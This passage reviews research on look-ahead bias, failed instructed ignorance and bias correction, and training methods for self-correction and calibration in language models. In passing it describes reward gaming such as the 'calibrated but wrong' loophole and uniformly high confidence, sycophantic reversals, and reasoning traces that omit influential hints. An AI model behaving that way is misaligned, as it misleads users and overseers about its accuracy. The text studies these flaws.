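A model can also know an outcome from its training data. A model asked to forecast the economy as of September 2008 may draw on what it learned about the months that followed, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) tested for it in an early study, *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*. They assumed that some events can't be predicted from a given set of information, so a model that predicts them anyway has probably used later knowledge. They found signs of this when models predicted companies' risk factors from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

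Look-ahead bias differs from hindsight bias as psychologists define it. Fischhoff got a baseline from students who judged the Gurkha war without knowing how it ended. An experimenter can't get a similar baseline for the 2008 crisis from a model trained on accounts of it. Human experiments would have the same problem if they used famous events, which is a good reason to choose unfamiliar ones.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured how much a date alone changes a model's forecasts. For each of 258 months from 2005 to 2026, a model used economic data as published at the time to write eight hypotheses about the market, each with a predicted direction. Jia tested four versions of the data. The first gave the date and its context, the second removed both, the third restored only the date, and the fourth attached a false date, 66 months away, to the real data.

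The main measure was the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months minus the share in 36 calm months. The effect of the date is

date effect = gap with the date − gap without it.

The economic data are the same in both versions, so if adding the date widens the gap, the model must be using information about the period from its training.

The date had a significant effect in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three open models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Size did not explain the pattern. The effect appeared in a 2026 model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, but not in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. That version of Llama seemed able to recall outcomes up to the end of its training data, so a model can have information about an outcome without the date prompting it to use that information.

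When Jia used a false date, the pessimism tended to match the date rather than the data. In a smaller test on Treasury yields, false dates moved the gap by up to 64 points. The models may not have remembered what the market did in a particular month, since a general association between 2008 and crisis would be enough to explain the effect. The size of the effect also changed when the same model ran at a different numerical precision, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

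Telling models to ignore what came later does not solve the problem. Jia cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), in which Zehan Li and colleagues found that models told to respect an earlier cutoff still showed a 52% performance gap compared with true ignorance. Even if the instruction lowered a model's score to the right level, the model might only be imitating a worse forecaster.

Testing on events after the training data end is safer, as is training a model only on text from before a given date. The first option requires care because the knowledge that affects a model's answers can end earlier than its developer reports, by up to eight months in Jia's tests. Jhang's everyday situations mostly avoid the problem because they have no dates or well-known outcomes.

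### Ignoring information and not having it

When the unwanted information is in the prompt, an experimenter can remove it and see how the model answers without it. Christian and Mazor did this with 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blind version that mentioned neither gender nor race.

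The researchers measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no", then took the absolute difference between the full and blind versions. A difference of 1.34 would turn an even chance of "yes" into 79%, and 3.85 would turn it into 98%.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1, distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
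| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blind answers. Telling them to decide as if they didn't know, the instruction most like a hindsight experiment, moved them furthest.

The first three instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but they also changed how the models answered in general. Qwen, for instance, answered "yes" more often for everyone. An instruction can therefore make the average treatment of two groups more equal while making individual decisions less like the blind decisions.

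Some cases look like overcorrection. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen shifted in the opposite direction, from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 after an instruction not to discriminate. These are selected examples, but they show that a prompt meant to remove a bias can reverse it, which makes overcorrection a more credible explanation for Jhang's results.

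They also expose a weakness in Jhang's measure. Because b is a signed average, upward and downward shifts cancel. An average shift of two points could mean that a model nearly reproduced each of its foresight estimates, or that it was far off on many of them, in both directions. The average absolute difference would distinguish these cases, as it does for Christian and Mazor.

To remedy this, the researchers let the model query a fresh copy of itself. GPT-4.1 did so in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Its questions never stated the person's race or gender, but 33% and 18% of them, respectively, still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it. This also reduced their tendency to side with a user's stated opinion. The method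 does not work for knowledge from training, because the copy has the same knowledge.

### People and models, point by point

The human and model tests are most alike on perceived inevitability. Fischhoff and Jhang both disclosed an outcome and asked for its probability, with and without an instruction to answer as if the outcome were unknown. The instruction made little difference in people. In GPT-6.1 Sol, disclosure raised the probability by 46 points without the instruction and lowered it by two points with it.

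The materials differed, however. Fischhoff's students divided 100% among four outcomes, while Jhang's models judged each everyday effect separately. People had rated the same effects, but only in foresight, so there is no human hindsight score for those items. Jhang also asked only for probabilities, not whether the effect was inevitable or foreseeable.

Removing the outcome and asking again gives a second comparison. When Salmen and colleagues did this, people's estimates returned almost exactly to the uninformed average. Christian and Mazor did something similar with a redacted copy. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but individual answers were further from the blind ones than with no instruction.

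The two results may differ less than they appear to. Salmen's team compared averages, which can match even if most individual answers are wrong, and a person who already knows the outcome can't give a blind answer. The models also judged loans and scholarships rather than the probability of an outcome, so the tests used similar procedures for different tasks.

**Unawareness of influence.** Salmen's participants were poor judges of how the outcome had affected them, but Jhang did not ask the models anything comparable. The nearest evidence is that reasoning traces can leave out a hint that changed the answer, but leaving something out is different from misreporting one's own judgment. An experimenter could easily test this directly by asking a model to estimate the outcome's influence, then comparing that estimate with the actual difference between its answers with and without knowledge of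 the outcome.

People and models both tend to favour their own earlier choices. Some of the tests used on the two are fairly similar, such as the one that Zhuang and colleagues adapted from human research. The experiments that changed who had supposedly made the choice are less alike, because the human one measured memory of the options and the one on Gemma measured how often the model changed its answer.

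People who learn an outcome tend to misremember their forecasts as closer to it than they were. No published study appears to have tested for this in models by asking one, after it revised an answer, how sure it had been of the first, although this is the human comparison closest to self-correction. Cash and colleagues asked chatbots to estimate their scores before and after a task, but not to recall the earlier estimate.

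Copying the human design directly would not work well, because the model can repeat its first confidence figure if it is still in the conversation, and if the experimenter deletes it, there is no earlier figure to report. A better test would record the token probability of the first answer without showing it to the model, have the model review the answer, and then ask how confident it had been in the first answer. Half of the questions could skip the review, to show how accurate such reports are without one. If models reported lower initial confidence in abandoned answers than the recorded probabilities justified, that would resemble the human bias. The experimenter would also have to ask for stated confidence before the review, in a separate copy of the conversation, because stated figures and token probabilities often disagree even when nothing has changed.

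## Attempts to make revision follow correctness

Temperature scaling after the last round, moving an answer into the user's message, and training a small network such as MTCal all adjust the confidence figure without changing how the model revises. Other researchers have tried to change the model or the revision procedure. Some aim to make the model give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and others aim to make its confidence match its accuracy, but few have measured both.

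### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and those that earn a high reward become more likely. Each model answered, read a warning that "there might be an error in the solution above", and answered again. A program checked the answers during training, but the models never saw the results.

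Simpler methods had failed. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers taught the model to correct the mistakes in the training data better than the ones it made itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both answers about equally, and the model soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns as much reward as correcting a mistake, so the reward did not favor learning to correct.

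SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model, so that any improvement has to come from revising. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of

α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. A repair earns α and a harmful flip costs α. The table shows the results on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

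| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points compares the model before training, when revising lowered its score by 11.2 points, with the model after it, when revising raised its score by 4.4. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained only to answer once got 61.8% right. SCoRe's final score was 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems, but it needed two answers per problem. Revision helped more in programming, where it raised the score from 52.4% to 64.6%.

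Training can therefore teach models to improve their answers when they revise. Kumar and colleagues did not measure confidence, so we don't know whether SCoRe also made the models recalibrate or only made them better at choosing when to swap answers.

The bonus can reward a model more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. If α is 2, the total rewards are 3 and 2 respectively. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) criticizes rewards for improvement on these grounds. It also found that, on questions about videos, rewarding only the final answer made reflection useful but did not improve first answers. In SCoRe the bonus did no visible harm, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without it. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison, for example in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026).

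### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on the model's stated confidence q as well:

reward = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part subtracted is the Brier penalty. Take an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

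| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

An answer with probability p of being right, given with stated confidence q, earns p² − (q − p)² on average. The model earns the most for that answer when q equals p, which gives p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

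A reward for calibration alone would not have this property. A model could avoid the whole penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls "calibrated but wrong". With the combined reward, such an answer earns zero, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. But with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

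Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on six other benchmarks.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other benchmarks, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
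| Right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA, but it also raised accuracy by 23 points, which would have lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to about 0.30 if confidence had stayed the same. Confidence must instead have risen to nearly 100% on every answer, and it no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point and made confidence informative, although calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was still large.

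Training improved calibration far more than prompting did. When the model trained on the ordinary reward had to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model's ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when it skipped that analysis. The analysis comes after the answer and cannot change it, so it can affect only the stated confidence. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to recalibrate when it reviews its work, but they are not evidence about models that may also revise their answers.

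The method does not always work. In a few lightly tuned runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a similar reward left average confidence at 91% to 93% while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. Training the same model directly on confidence targets taken from a probe reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.031.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used direct training to repair token-probability confidence after reinforcement learning. Averaged over seven tasks, Qwen3-4B's ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The training covered the same seven tasks, so the improvement may not carry over to others. Accuracy in school arithmetic rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when the model trained on its own correct solutions, but fell to 83.1% when it trained on the benchmark's solutions.

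### One confidence figure for each claim

A long answer may contain many claims, some much less certain than others. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to list their claims with a separate confidence for each. They first tried one reward for both correctness and calibration, and about 95% of the confidence figures were above 0.9. As training made more claims correct, giving every claim high confidence became an easy way to earn the reward. The algorithm also compared whole responses containing different claims, so differences in how many claims were correct outweighed differences in calibration. Damani's theorem identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

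Liu and Wang's method, CURE, trains confidence separately from correctness. The model first learns to prefer one of two responses that make the same claims with different confidence. A later stage rewards correct claims without adjusting the text that expresses confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a benchmark of factual requests, CURE only slightly outperformed the best joint training on accuracy (84.4% against 83.9%) and ECE (0.136 against 0.143). Its advantage in AUROC was clearer (0.667 against 0.621).

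On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% in the original model to 65.9% in the trained model, while ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. Part of the increase in ECE may come from how confidence was measured, because the original model's confidence came from token probabilities and the trained model's from its own statements.

### Rewarding gradual progress in reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tried to reduce rationalization in reasoning traces. They forced the model to answer at several points in each trace and measured how often its answer matched the final one. On commonsense questions, traces with a high match rate from the start contained 2.8 times as many logical flaws as traces where the rate rose gradually. On two of the other three benchmarks, the difference was only about 10%.

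During training, the researchers cut each trace at six points, made the model answer at each one, and measured how often it was right. They multiplied the six shares of correct answers, in order, by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, added the results, and subtracted a multiple of the sum from the training signal. If the share rises evenly from 0 to 100%, the sum is −0.70, so subtracting it adds a bonus. If the model is right from the start and stays right, the sum is zero and the trace gets no bonus.

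On hard arithmetic puzzles, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 19.1% without this signal and 61.1% with it. The share of responses with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. Some of the gain came from partial credit for traces that touched on the right answer but ended with a wrong one. When the signal was applied only to traces that ended with the right answer, the gain on the hard puzzles was still 24 points.

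Despite the paper's title, the training signal measures how often partial reasoning leads to the right answer and does not require confidence to match accuracy. Gai and colleagues do not report calibration error. The signal could also discourage a model from committing early to an answer it can reliably recall. The trained model acknowledged a misleading hint in 22.2% of competition problems, up from 15.2%, which is some evidence that its traces became more honest.

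### Confidence from past results

All these methods alter the model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an unaltered model a record of its earlier work. Each entry contains a task, the model's reflection on its solution, its stated confidence, the grade, and a lesson it wrote after seeing the grade.

After the model answers a new task, XConf finds the 50 most similar past cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. If the model said 90% in those cases but was right in 60% of them, the first estimate is 60%. The model then reads the cases and states a new confidence, which XConf averages with the first estimate.

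The answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Compared with ordinary stated confidence, ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.060 and AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.756 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks in simulated phone apps, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.087 and AUROC rose from 0.703 to 0.882. Across nine benchmarks and four models, withholding the least confident tenth of answers raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 4.8 points.

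The grades have to come from outside the model. Grades from a separate model that matched the true grades 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded itself, the record worked worse than one with no grades, because the model had marked its confident errors as correct. XConf thus depends on outside grades for earlier answers, though it gives the model no grade for the current one.

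### Comparing an answer with its rivals

A model may be confident in an answer only because the prompt presents it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) introduces a method, DINCO, in which the model writes several alternative answers and rates each one separately. DINCO then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total across all the answers. If a model gives its answer 90% and three incompatible alternatives 80%, 70% and 60%, the total is 300% and the corrected confidence is 90/300, or 30%. This corrects the inflated totals that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for mutually exclusive options.

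DINCO combines this figure with the agreement between repeated answers. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its ECE was 0.089, compared with 0.263 for a measure based on the probability of the answer's tokens. The two measures separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (0.786 and 0.800). With ten calls to the model, DINCO also did better than a measure based only on agreement between 100 answers. Like XConf, it corrects the confidence without changing the answer.

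DINCO resembles asking people to consider the opposite, since both bring up neglected possibilities. But people have to think of reasons for the alternatives and then adjust their own judgment, whereas DINCO adjusts confidence by arithmetic. A long list of alternatives can also backfire with people, and there is no obvious reason it would with DINCO. But if the model's list leaves out the right answer, the total may be too low and the corrected confidence too high.

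### Writing down confidence before a challenge

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) draws on hindsight research, including Fischhoff's, and on the writer Annie Duke's advice to record your beliefs and your confidence in them before you learn the outcome. Before an agent reads the user's reply, Bui's method has it privately list the main claims behind its work, the checks it has made and its confidence in each claim. If the reply is vague and confidence in a claim was at least 50%, the agent keeps the work and asks what failed. If the reply is specific, the agent checks the objection, or fixes the claim directly if confidence was low.

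Bui tested five Gemini models on 20 reports and calculations, 15 of them sound and five flawed. A user wrongly objected to the sound ones and correctly pointed out the faults in the others.

| Procedure | Passed after the reply (of 100) | Sound drafts spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts fixed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 58 | 41 | 24 |
| Record written after reading the reply | 65 | 34 | 24 |
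| Record without confidence figures | 66 | 32 | 23 |
| Full record written before the reply | 89 | 9 | 23 |

Bui attributes the gain to timing, because an agent that has already read the complaint writes a record that agrees with it. This resembles hindsight bias more closely than most self-correction experiments do, although a complaint is not an outcome and may be wrong. The table also shows that timing was not enough, since an early record without confidence figures helped no more than a late one. The rule for responding depends on those figures, which perhaps explains the result. The benefit came from the weaker models. Gemini 4.0 Argon passed 19 of 20 drafts without a record and 18 with one.

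In a larger test on computer code, a complaint without a specific failing case lowered the agents' confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. The agents withdrew 12.2% of their correct judgments without a record and 0.02% with one. The low figure is partly expected, because the rule requires the agent to stand by its judgment when a complaint is vague. But neither the rule nor the record worked without the other.

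A model that resisted every objection would also avoid these reversals, so Bui ran a test in which half of the users' hints were valid. The average of two rates, the share of bad hints resisted and the share of good hints accepted, rose by about six to seven points in the four models tested. Prompts telling the models to be stubborn reduced false reversals only by making them reject more good hints. The record can still make a model keep an early mistake. On financial questions, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and keeping it after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy.

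Bui also tried a version with no user, which is close to intrinsic self-correction. The model wrote a draft, rated the claims it depended on and rechecked the least certain one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 4.0 Argon's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.6% and its Brier score improved from 0.438 to 0.344. One point of accuracy can account for only about 0.01 of that improvement, so most of it came from more accurate confidence. A model that gave every answer 46.6% confidence would have scored 0.249, so Argon was still badly overconfident.

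### The limit on filtering revisions

A system could let a model revise freely and then block the harmful changes, instead of changing how the model revises. In *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026), Hu argues that this is harder than it sounds, because a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. To decide whether to block a change, the system therefore has to judge whether the first answer was right, and the signals available to it limit how well it can do this.

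Hu tested the argument by showing models how many peers disagreed with them, but not why. Across six model families, the best available signals separated right first answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. Separating harmful revisions from the rest was usually no easier. A confidence filter caught about 95% of the harmful revisions but also blocked most of the helpful ones. A simple word-based classifier applied to the models' explanations for their revisions did no better than chance, at 0.46, as one would expect if many of the explanations were rationalizations.

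Hu also steered the models' activations along a direction associated with correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B, moderate steering changed the rates of harmful and helpful revision by amounts within 0.01 of each other. In Qwen2.5-3B, the strongest setting was more selective, cutting the share of right answers the model changed by about 62 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by about 30. Hu rejects this as a way to curb harmful revision because it also prevents corrections. But it could still raise accuracy where most first answers are right, particularly since some of the prevented changes would have replaced one wrong answer with another. Llama showed no such effect, so it may not generalize.

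The argument limits how well a filter can work, but an imperfect filter can still help, depending on how many of the proposed changes are harmful. This fits the mixed results of Zhang's learned gate. The limit also differs before and after a review, because a model that works the problem out again and finds a definite error has a better signal than it started with. The experiments do not test this, because Hu's tally gave the models nothing to work out.

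This also explains how Bui's record can help without contradicting Hu. An agent that has run tests has good evidence about its work, and the record keeps it from discarding that evidence in response to a complaint. The method helps the agent use the evidence it has, but can't make it more accurate than that evidence allows.

For revision to follow correctness, a system needs new information before it revises, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a verifier with its own access to the answer. More opinions from similar models are a poor substitute. In Hu's group experiments on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly wrong reached the right consensus at most 32% of the time, and adding more models did not help. A unanimously wrong panel also caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a divided one.

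Outside evidence helps only if it is relevant to the answer, as Tran's experiment with retrieved sentences showed. Passing a code test is evidence only for the behavior the test checks, so a model that treats it as proof that the whole program works will still be overconfident.
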